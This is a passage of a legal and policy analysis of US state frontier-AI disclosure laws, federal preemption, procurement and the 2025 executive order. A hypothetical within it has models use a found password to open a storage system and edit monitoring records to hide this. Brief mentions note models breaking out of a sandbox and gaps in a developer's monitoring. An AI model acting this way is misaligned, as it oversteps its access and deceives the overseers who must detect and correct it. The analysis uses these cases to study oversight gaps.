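The Supreme Court made it less certain when *Zauderer* applies in its 2018 decision *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required clinics that counsel women against abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The justices voted five to four not to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice did not describe the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since disagreed about how controversial a disclosure must be before *Zauderer* no longer applies. Sokhansanj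 and Arnold mention rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, where scientists disagreed about the risk.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked part of a law that made social media companies report how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges called these "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" and applied strict scrutiny. But they suggested a state could require a company to publish its existing moderation policies. In a separate case, the court blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children.

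The Ninth Circuit's ruling of November 9, 2026 on two California climate laws is probably the closest comparison. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the judges let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about their business. They held that California probably could not make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish a report on their financial risks from climate change. The risk report required subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue, and the state could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

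Frontier disclosure laws mix plain facts with judgments of this kind, so a court might uphold some duties and block others.

| What a frontier law requires | Nearest Ninth Circuit ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A model's release date, languages and intended uses | Companies must report their own emissions | The state probably wins |
| The date and a description of a safety incident | Same | The state probably wins |
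| A published safety framework | *X Corp.* suggested that states may require companies to publish existing policies | The state probably wins if the company already has a framework; less certain if it must write one |
| A public summary of catastrophic risk assessments | California probably may not require climate-risk reports | Uncertain |

California has better arguments for SB 53 than it had for its climate-risk law. Under SB 53, a developer assesses risks from its own product, usually with tests it ran itself, whereas the climate report covered how an outside problem might affect a company's finances. California's legislators also found that voluntary safety disclosures had been inconsistent, which helps answer the argument that the state should have relied on them. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors.

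The state's weak point is that catastrophic AI risk, like climate risk, is politically contested. A developer can conclude that its model poses little risk, but the judges objected to the climate reporting requirement even though a company could have concluded that climate change posed little risk to its finances.

Keeping reports confidential may not protect the state either. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in the case about children even though businesses had to show their reports only to the attorney general, on request. An opponent could cite that ruling to challenge SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

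In August 2025, however, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that made drug companies report pricing information. The judges treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Oregon wanted to give buyers more information and did not claim that the reports themselves would lower prices. Judge Lucy Koh called it "common sense" that publishing the data would help, Philomath News reported. By the same reasoning, California would have to show that SB 53 informs the public, which is much easier than proving that it prevents disasters. Judge Bea dissented in part because he considered a company's account of its pricing strategy non-commercial speech, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025).

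xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 is testing how these rules apply to AI. The law requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, days before the law took effect. On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he doubted that *Zauderer* applied to disclosures so far removed from misleading advertising, so he used the intermediate test instead. He said xAI still had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

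The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had published no decision by November 28. Even a clear win for California would settle only part of the question for SB 53, because a training-data summary consists of facts, while a risk assessment is partly opinion.

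Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The appeals court for New York has been more receptive to disclosure laws, and in 2009 it applied *Zauderer* to a New York City rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. All three states could reduce the risk by asking developers which tests they ran, what the results were and which safeguards they applied. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments for this reason. The public would lose little from the change, since readers can draw their own conclusions from good test results.

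### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer that this power also limits state laws, even where Congress has not acted. The main purpose of this limit, known as the dormant commerce clause, is to stop states from protecting local businesses against out-of-state competitors.

The Supreme Court narrowed the objection considerably in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers admitted that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike, but argued that a state may not control how people farm beyond its borders.

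All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. The producers also argued, under a test from 1970, that the law's burden on commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. They lost this argument 5–4, and the five justices in the majority gave different reasons. A company can therefore still make this argument, but it needs evidence of a substantial burden.

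A frontier developer would struggle to find that evidence. SB 53 applies equally to companies inside and outside California, and many of the companies it covers are Californian. It requires developers to publish documents, most of which the leading companies were already publishing, whereas farmers had to rebuild their barns or give up a large market. A developer can also use one framework nationwide if that framework satisfies the strictest state's law.

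Opponents have a better argument about the combined effect of many laws. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". If states began to require conflicting tests, or one prohibited a disclosure that another demanded, the burden on a nationwide product could become substantial. The existing laws are far from imposing such a burden. For example, a developer that reports an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours can send California the same information well before its 15-day deadline.

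The business groups that challenged California's climate laws also relied on the dormant commerce clause, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes. In August 2025 the trial judge declined to block the laws. The Ninth Circuit partly disagreed, but on First Amendment grounds.

### Conflict with existing federal law

Congress has not expressly displaced state AI laws, but a court can still find that an older federal statute overrides one. The court would have to conclude that a company cannot obey both laws, that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve, or that Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left states no room to regulate it.

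The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has put forward the administration's most developed argument of this kind. Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The argument has four steps:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices.
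2. AI companies lead customers to expect a system that tries to answer accurately and do what they ask.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those customers.
4. A state law that makes a company do this conflicts with Section 5, so federal law displaces it.

The main example in FTC (2026) is Colorado's law on AI and discrimination. The FTC reasons that a company afraid of liability for biased results may alter accurate outputs. It describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

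This argument hardly fits a frontier disclosure law. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about growing a pathogen because its framework promises safeguards against biological weapons. An opponent of SB 53 could argue that California pressured the company into withholding a truthful answer, but California let the company choose its safeguards and required it to publish them. The FTC also says honest disclosure can prevent deception.

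Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the FTC might not accept a disclosure "buried in terms of service". Few users read safety frameworks, so a cautious developer might add a visible notice to its product. The firm thinks state rules on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. It adds that the FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5 if the law presses companies to change outputs in ways they cannot easily explain. That argument is more plausible against Colorado's law than against SB 53, which also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

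The FTC's statement would not bind the states even if it were final, and the commission would still have to persuade a judge that a particular state law requires deception. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's stated view that federal law displaced state lawsuits over drug labels. Public comments on the FTC's proposal closed on July 31, and the agency gave no date for a final version, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. Broadband Breakfast still described it as a proposal in late November.

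The First Amendment also restricts the FTC. In comments on the proposal, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, and two allies argued that the commission would end up judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The FTC is poorly placed to make that judgment because it objects to states influencing model outputs.

### Whether federal contractors can escape state duties

Intergovernmental immunity bars a state from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or the companies it deals with. A developer that supplies the Pentagon might try to use this immunity against SB 53.

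In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for sick workers at the Hanford nuclear site to win compensation. The law applied only to people who worked for the federal government's contractors there, so it singled out those contractors for costs that other employers did not have to bear.

The three frontier laws make no such distinction, so a developer owes the same duties whether it sells to the military, banks or students. A better precedent for the states is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), in which the Supreme Court narrowly allowed a state to make liquor suppliers label bottles bound for military bases and file monthly reports on their shipments. Some suppliers had responded by raising prices or refusing to sell to the bases, but this did not make the rules unconstitutional.

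A state law that treats everyone alike can still interfere too much with federal work. California passed a law to phase out privately run detention centres, including those that hold immigrants for the federal government. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a large panel of Ninth Circuit judges concluded that the law was probably unconstitutional because it would in effect have let the state override a federal decision about how to detain people.

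A duty to publish a safety framework does not override any federal decision of this kind, but the emergency power to shut down a model that California agencies proposed in November 2026 might well do so. If the Pentagon were using the model in an operation, a state shutdown order would raise much the same objection as the detention law. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting copies that run on federal systems.

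California also dealt with some conflicts in advance, since SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Suppose a developer sells one model to the public and supplies another to the Pentagon under a contract that requires it to keep the second model's existence secret. The developer would not have to publish a transparency report about the secret model, but it would still need a framework and would have to publish a report on the public model.

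A developer and a friendly agency could try to widen this exception by agreeing to broad secrecy terms. But the exception covers only strict conflicts, and SB 53 already lets companies redact material for national security, so a developer can often comply with both the contract and the statute. A federal contract may therefore excuse a developer from making a particular disclosure, but not from complying with the law as a whole.

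### The executive order and its deadlines

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that might "compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution.

The order gave work to several agencies, and most missed their deadlines.

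| Step | Deadline | Position by early December 2026 | Legal effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | In place since January | None unless it wins in court |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | March 11 | Missed; apparently still unpublished | None by itself |
| Broadband-funding condition | March 11 | Missed; apparently still undefined | Could cost a state money but not cancel its law |
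| FTC statement on deception | March 11 | Proposed in July; not final | None by itself |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list | Could displace state rules only if the FCC has the authority |

S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that a January 9 Justice Department memo established the task force, a day before the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce and FTC steps were more than a month late by late April.

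The FCC proceeding could be the greatest threat to SB 53 and similar state laws, because Trump wants the commission to consider a reporting standard that would override conflicting ones. But the FCC regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and no statute clearly gives it power over AI models. The proceeding's deadline also depends on a list that the Commerce Department does not appear to have published.

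None of these federal steps appears to have blocked or changed SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. California's law took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs in 2026 knowing about the threats.

### The Colorado lawsuits

Colorado was the only state Trump criticised by name in the order. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful bias in automated decisions about things such as jobs and housing. Trump argued that this might force models to give false results. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act.

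Neither suit produced a ruling on the law. On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

The lawsuits probably gave legislators a reason to hurry, but Colorado had other reasons to change course. When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he expressed concern that it would hamper innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

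Colorado's rewrite of its law did not satisfy federal officials. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC published its proposal almost four months late, after Colorado had changed the law. The commissioners also objected to the revised version, because a company might still be liable for discrimination by its customers. A state that weakens its law to avoid a federal challenge therefore cannot be sure of avoiding one.

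The Colorado episode is weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court, because Colorado's original act imposed duties concerning the results of automated decisions, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans.

### The threat to broadband money

The broadband condition applies to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme that helps states connect homes and businesses to fast internet. About half the money will remain after states pay for construction. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny this remainder to states with onerous AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

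That qualification may remove much of the threat. Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives states, but it has to state them clearly, and the 2021 statute that created BEAD has no condition about AI laws. House Democrats called the plan "blatantly unlawful", while an official at the agency that runs BEAD said the restriction would affect only "a handful of states" (*Roth*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

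The agency has repeatedly postponed its guidance. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hoped to finish it within two months. On June 30, the head of the broadband agency promised it "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September, the agency decided to spend some of the remaining $21 billion on places that still lacked service, but said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States received lists of eligible locations in November (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026). No state is publicly known to have lost broadband money over an AI law.

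Trump also told agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an existing disfavoured law could receive the money if it signed an agreement not to enforce that law during the grant period. Signing such an agreement would seriously threaten California's SB 53, because only the state's Attorney General can seek the law's penalties.

Legislators have reacted to the threat even without a final rule. In Missouri, colleagues warned State Senator Joe Nicola that a bill on liability for AI harms could cost the state $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). In Louisiana, representatives said they had withdrawn or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them the White House objected.

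The delay may even have made the threat more effective. When Senator Brian Schatz asked in April whether states were supposed to avoid AI legislation altogether, Lutnick did not define "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026). A state that loses money under a published rule can challenge it in court, but legislators who fear an unwritten rule have to guess what it will cover, and their safest option is to drop the bill.

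The threat has not stopped states from passing AI laws generally. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws by about mid-2026. It concludes that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

### The White House letter on Utah's bill

The White House also opposed Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia that closely resembled SB 53. It used essentially the same computing and revenue thresholds. Like SB 53, it would have set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, let whistleblowers sue and made large developers publish safety plans. It also called for a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors could use.

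On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. The bill had passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

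The letter was probably an important reason, since Republicans control Utah's legislature and had been willing to advance the bill before the White House objected. The letter is also the clearest evidence that the administration's opposition extends to frontier disclosure laws. California, New York and Illinois have Democratic governors and legislatures, who have much less reason to follow advice from a Republican White House.

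Defying the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia politically. In June he won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have supported him for other reasons. He will enter the Utah Senate in 2027 and could reintroduce the bill there.

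## Whether either lever can do the other's work

If a court struck down SB 53's requirement for risk reports, or Congress displaced the state laws altogether, federal contracts could replace only a small part of what those laws provide. A contract binds only companies that want to sell to the government, and it mostly concerns the product an agency is buying. Disclosure laws are also a poor substitute for contracts, because an agency buying a model can test it, while a state office that receives a short summary of a risk assessment can't. Neither purchasing terms nor the state laws currently let an official stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

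### Eight jobs compared

In the table, "done" means a rule in force does the job, even if nobody has enforced it yet. "Possible but unused" means officials or legislators could add such a rule. "Out of reach" means purchasing could not do the job without a new federal statute.

| Job | Federal purchasing | State disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| Cover developers that do not sell to the government | Out of reach: a company has to want the sale | Done: coverage depends on computing power and revenue |
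| Inform the public | Possible but unused: vendors give documents to the agency, which could ask them to publish some | Done: developers publish frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions |
| Obtain secret evidence | Possible but unused for catastrophic risks: an agency could ask for test results in confidence | Done, but thinly: states receive confidential summaries, and Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents |
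| Require a technical safeguard | Possible but unused for catastrophic risks: GSA's clause requires a way for officials to oversee and intervene in the system they buy | Possible but unused: developers choose their own safeguards, though a legislature could set minimum ones |
| Stop a release | Out of reach: an agency can stop only its own use | Possible but unused: a legislature could give an office this power |
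| Reach internal use | Out of reach: terms on models the agency is not buying have too weak a link to the purchase | Done: developers send summaries of internal risks |
| Punish falsehood | Done: the False Claims Act covers knowingly false claims for federal money | Done: all three states can seek penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Survive a change of administration | Out of reach: a new President can revoke the orders | Done: repeal takes a vote, though federal law could displace the statutes |

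New York and Illinois come closer to controlling releases than the table suggests, because a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model there. A legislature could turn this requirement into a licence by adding a reason to refuse a filing, such as a failed audit. It would also have to raise the penalty for ignoring the rule. At $1,000 a day, a company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

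### Two developers, one federal contract

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, each earned $3 billion in 2026. Each already has a frontier model on the market and employs engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. In January 2027, each starts training a new model using more than 10^26 operations. Staff use the new model internally from April 1 to September 30, and the company releases it on October 1. Alder sells its older model directly to a civilian agency under GSA's clause, while Birch has no federal customers.

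| Stage | What Alder's contract adds | What state law requires of both |
|---|---|---|
| Training, January to March | Nothing | Follow a published framework, including its security for unreleased weights; keep disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois |
| Internal use, April to September | Nothing | Send each state a summary of any internal risk assessment every quarter |
| Incident, July 6 | Notify the agency within 72 hours if government data may be affected | If it is a critical safety incident, report to New York and Illinois by July 9 and to California by July 21 |
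| Release, October 1 | Nothing until Alder offers the agency the new model | Publish a transparency report with risk summaries |

Until July, Alder's contract makes no difference to the new model, because no agency is buying it. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) explains that even GSA's broader June draft concerned AI systems that process government data. State law already applies to both companies. Before their engineers rely heavily on the model in April, both must carry out whatever review they promised in their frameworks for extensive internal use. Each company then sends up to six summaries over the six months, two to each state.

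On July 6, each company's new model finds a password in an old log, uses it to open a storage system, and edits the monitoring records to hide what it did. Both companies decide the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so they report it to the states. Alder's storage system also holds files that agency staff uploaded to the older model, so Alder has to notify the agency too. If the model had instead opened a folder of Alder's own source code, it would have been just as dangerous, but the contract would probably not have required notice.

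The contract's rule is easier to apply, however, because investigators can establish whether a model opened a government file much more easily than whether the risk increased. A company that persuades itself that the risk has not increased owes the states no report, and nobody may ever check its reasoning. If both companies reached that conclusion, Birch would tell no one, but Alder would still have to tell its customer.

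In October, Alder offers the agency the new model. The agency can run its own tests and ask how Alder trained and tested the model, and it may learn more than any state office knows. But by then Alder's staff have used the model for six months and the public already has it. Refusing to buy the model would not take it off the market. Illinois's audits come even later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

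The contract matters most if a company lies. Suppose both companies falsely announce that their monitoring has never failed. Each state could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, so Birch risks about $3 million. If Alder knowingly made the same claim to win a $20 million federal order, and a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, Alder could owe another $60 million, three times the price, plus penalties. Under the one-dollar deals of 2025, the same calculation would have produced three dollars before penalties.

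### Federal standards that can replace state duties

California's legislators allowed for future federal incident-reporting rules. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for developers to follow instead of the state's reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The option covers only incident reporting, so a developer that chose it would still have to meet the state's requirements for a framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. New York and Illinois have their own versions of this option.

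| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
| Must the federal standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state still get copies of incident reports? | Not required | Yes, at the same time as federal officials | Not required |
| Does the law yield to a conflicting federal contract? | Yes, in a strict conflict | No such clause | No such clause |

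Federal guidance is usually voluntary, but once a developer opts into a designated guidance document, failing to meet it violates the state law. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* points out this rule in Illinois, and the other two states have it too. Suppose the Commerce Department's testing centre published a voluntary standard with a five-day reporting deadline, and California designated it. A large developer that opted in and took ten days to report could face a penalty in California, even though no federal official could punish it.

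California's version could also leave the state with less information than before. The developer would not have to send California its federal reports, and the state's annual report covers only incidents that its own office has reviewed. The New York State Legislature avoided this problem by requiring copies of the federal reports.

Illinois sets a harder test but lets the federal standard replace much more. The Act does not expressly require that standard to include public reports, so a federal programme with strict audits and confidential filings could arguably replace Illinois's published documents too. The state's emergency agency would have good grounds to refuse that substitution, because the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Act, and publication is central to how the Act works.

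Current federal purchasing rules would not qualify in any of the three states. GSA's 72-hour notice concerns government data, and the stated aim of the White House budget office's memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would let a developer replace its state duties with a federal agency agreement that met specified requirements. Lawmakers would have to draft those requirements carefully, or a company and a friendly agency could decide between themselves how much safety work the company had to do.

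### When a federal contract overrides a state duty

California's exception for federal contracts applies only to a contract "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer". A developer that supplies the Pentagon through a software firm has its contract with that firm, so a secrecy term that the firm passes down probably would not qualify. The military has used Claude through other companies' platforms. In New York and Illinois, a developer with either kind of contract would have to redact its documents for national security or persuade a court that federal law overrides the state duty.

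The exception could also weaken a safeguard. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer committed in its framework to making every version of a model refuse certain questions about pathogens, then contracted to supply a federal agency with a version without those refusals, California's law would probably excuse it for that version. New York's law has no matching exception.

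GSA's March draft came close to demanding this. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* summed up its effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden". GSA later dropped the terms, but Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. A careful developer would include an exception for government versions of its models in its framework from the start. The state laws probably allow such an exception, since they exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

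### One system card for two governments

A developer can use much of the same paperwork for federal buyers and state offices. Agencies must ask vendors for model, system or data cards, and Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that these include "identified risks and mitigations" and benchmark scores. All three states accept a transparency report included in a system card. One document can therefore meet both federal and state requirements if the developer publishes it by the release date and, for large developers, it includes the required summaries of catastrophic risk.

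Giving the card to an agency would not satisfy any of the state laws. An agency could accept a card that covered political bias but no more dangerous risks. None of the vendor documents covers internal use or is used to report incidents to a state.

Federal buyers may not examine these documents closely either. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the 2025 memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. California and New York also rely largely on developers' own assessments.

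Agencies could get more from using the documents that state law requires. A contracting officer could ask bidders for their published frameworks and latest transparency reports, then score how precisely they describe dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards. This would add almost no burden for large developers and would give them a reason to be specific. Under state law alone, they have an incentive to make vague promises, which are hard to break. A developer that knowingly repeated a false promise in its bid might also be liable under the False Claims Act.

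An agency could most easily defend this criterion when applied to the model it is buying. It would have trouble justifying giving a company a lower score for how it manages a model the government will never use. Smaller firms that build on another developer's model could submit that developer's public documents with little extra work.

The political obstacle is greater, because President Trump's December 2025 order treats some state disclosure duties as possible violations of the Constitution. His agencies are therefore unlikely to reward companies for complying with them. An agency could still ask for a safety framework without mentioning state law. The 2025 memorandum's advice against demanding model weights would not prevent this, because a published framework is available to anyone.

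### California as a customer

States buy AI too, so they can add purchasing conditions to their disclosure laws. Governor Newsom made a start on March 30, 2026. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), Newsom called public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". The order has three main parts that affect suppliers:

- **Certifications.** Two state departments had 120 days, until July 28, to recommend certifications in which vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards. The listed concerns are illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance.
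- **Federal designations.** The state's chief information security officer must review any new federal supply-chain risk designation. If the officer considers one improper, the departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company.
- **Contractor responsibility.** Another agency had the same 120 days to recommend how the state could avoid contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

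Law firms disagree about how much the order changed. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) says the order establishes new requirements for suppliers, while Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it legally modest. Ropes & Gray's reading fits the text better, because Newsom asked for recommendations and did not create a certification. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order neither has the force of law nor directs agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

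The list of concerns in Newsom's order does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. He had signed SB 53 six months earlier and could have asked vendors to certify that they complied with it. The list is not exhaustive, so the departments could still add such a certification. As written, the order deals mostly with harms that SB 53 leaves out, so California is using procurement and its transparency law for largely separate purposes.

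The review of federal designations looks like a response to Anthropic's exclusion, since Newsom signed the order four days after Judge Lin's first ruling for the company. But the review covers only "new" designations, and Anthropic's dated from early March. It would also have little practical effect. A federal designation doesn't stop a California department from buying Claude with its own money, and state guidance couldn't release a state body from the terms of its own Pentagon contract. The guidance would mainly reassure officials who might otherwise drop a supplier out of caution.

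The Government Contractor (2026), a legal publication on procurement, predicted that California's terms would probably affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. That is plausible for a certificate that costs little to sign but less so for an expensive safeguard, because the largest developers could probably give up California's purchases as easily as the federal government's.

A state buyer also has less freedom than a private one. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from repeat violators of federal labour law, because the state was adding its own punishment in a field that Congress had reserved for federal officials. Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier AI, so for now California is freer to exclude companies over their safety records than Wisconsin was to exclude labour law violators.

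### The case for purchasing alone

There is a reasonable argument for relying entirely on federal purchasing. Most of the leading developers have sold to agencies, and a developer often serves many customers from the same weights, so a safeguard that agencies required in those weights might reach other customers too. A buyer can inspect secret test results and revise its terms within months. Its terms can also cover companies other than the one that signs the contract. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that GSA's June draft would reach developers that "may not be party to the prime contract".

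Procurement can secure a safeguard only if the government wants it and the developer wants the sale. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called the March draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' duties when they use AI. But when GSA published it, agencies were under government orders to stop using Anthropic's technology, which put one of the leading developers beyond the draft's reach. Anthropic could afford to lose those sales because government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue.

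GSA has since narrowed the June draft's reach to subcontractors that handle government data. The federal documentation rules are also temporary. Crowell & Moring notes that the 2025 memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, even if no President revokes it. Most importantly, Alder's contract did nothing about the new model during training, and it required a notice in July only because the model happened to open a storage system that held government files. If purchasing were the only lever, the public would have to rely on luck in the months before a model's release.

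### The case for disclosure alone

It is easier to argue that disclosure laws are enough on their own, because they apply to every developer above the thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

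A developer trains a general-purpose model once and is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for Ohio, so the market share matters less than it might seem. California's law also covered the main American developers before New York and Illinois acted. Those two states mainly added faster deadlines, higher penalties for repeat violations, a rulemaking office and audits.

A defender of disclosure could add that published information lets customers avoid a badly tested model and insurers charge its maker more. The federal government could be one of those customers, using the states' reports without demanding any of its own.

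But these people need both a reason and enough evidence to act. A business that likes a cheap, capable model has little reason to reject it over a risk that falls mostly on strangers. OpenAI had a published framework when its models broke into Hugging Face, but it did not keep the sandbox secure.

Readers also cannot judge tests whose details are too dangerous to publish. METR learned of weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring from material the company had withheld from the public. Illinois auditors will see such material too, but only to check whether a company complied with the law and its own plan.

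### The case for using both

Contracts and disclosure laws together would cover more than either does alone. State law applies to Birch, which never sells to the federal government, and to Alder in the months before a sale. Alder's contract lets its customer ask for evidence that would be unsafe to publish, and Alder could owe large damages if it knowingly lies to win federal money.

State officials can also pass on what they learn. California can send incident reports to the federal government, and New York's office can share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. A federal agency could then learn about an incident at Alder that its contract did not require Alder to report, or about an incident at Birch before buying anything from it. But state officials might hesitate to send sensitive reports to an administration that opposes their laws, and federal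 buyers would have to know how to use them.

Even full cooperation would leave a serious gap. Before April, the only minimum containment standards Alder and Birch had to meet were those promised in their own frameworks. After the model hid evidence of its actions in July, neither company had to stop using it unless its framework required that. If both had decided to release the uncorrected model the next day, the states could have demanded reports and the agency could have refused to buy it, but none of them could have blocked the release. Contracting officers cannot close this gap because it exists before there is anything to buy, but legislators could. In November, California's agencies proposed baseline safety standards and an emergency shutdown power, either of which would require a new law.

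## How a federal statute would change the division of work

Congress could pass a single national disclosure law and add a power to stop a dangerous model, a power that federal buyers, California, New York and Illinois all lack today. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would do both. As introduced in July 2026, it would also displace most of the three states' requirements, but its Democratic sponsor has since proposed letting stronger state laws survive.

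### From a moratorium to a bill

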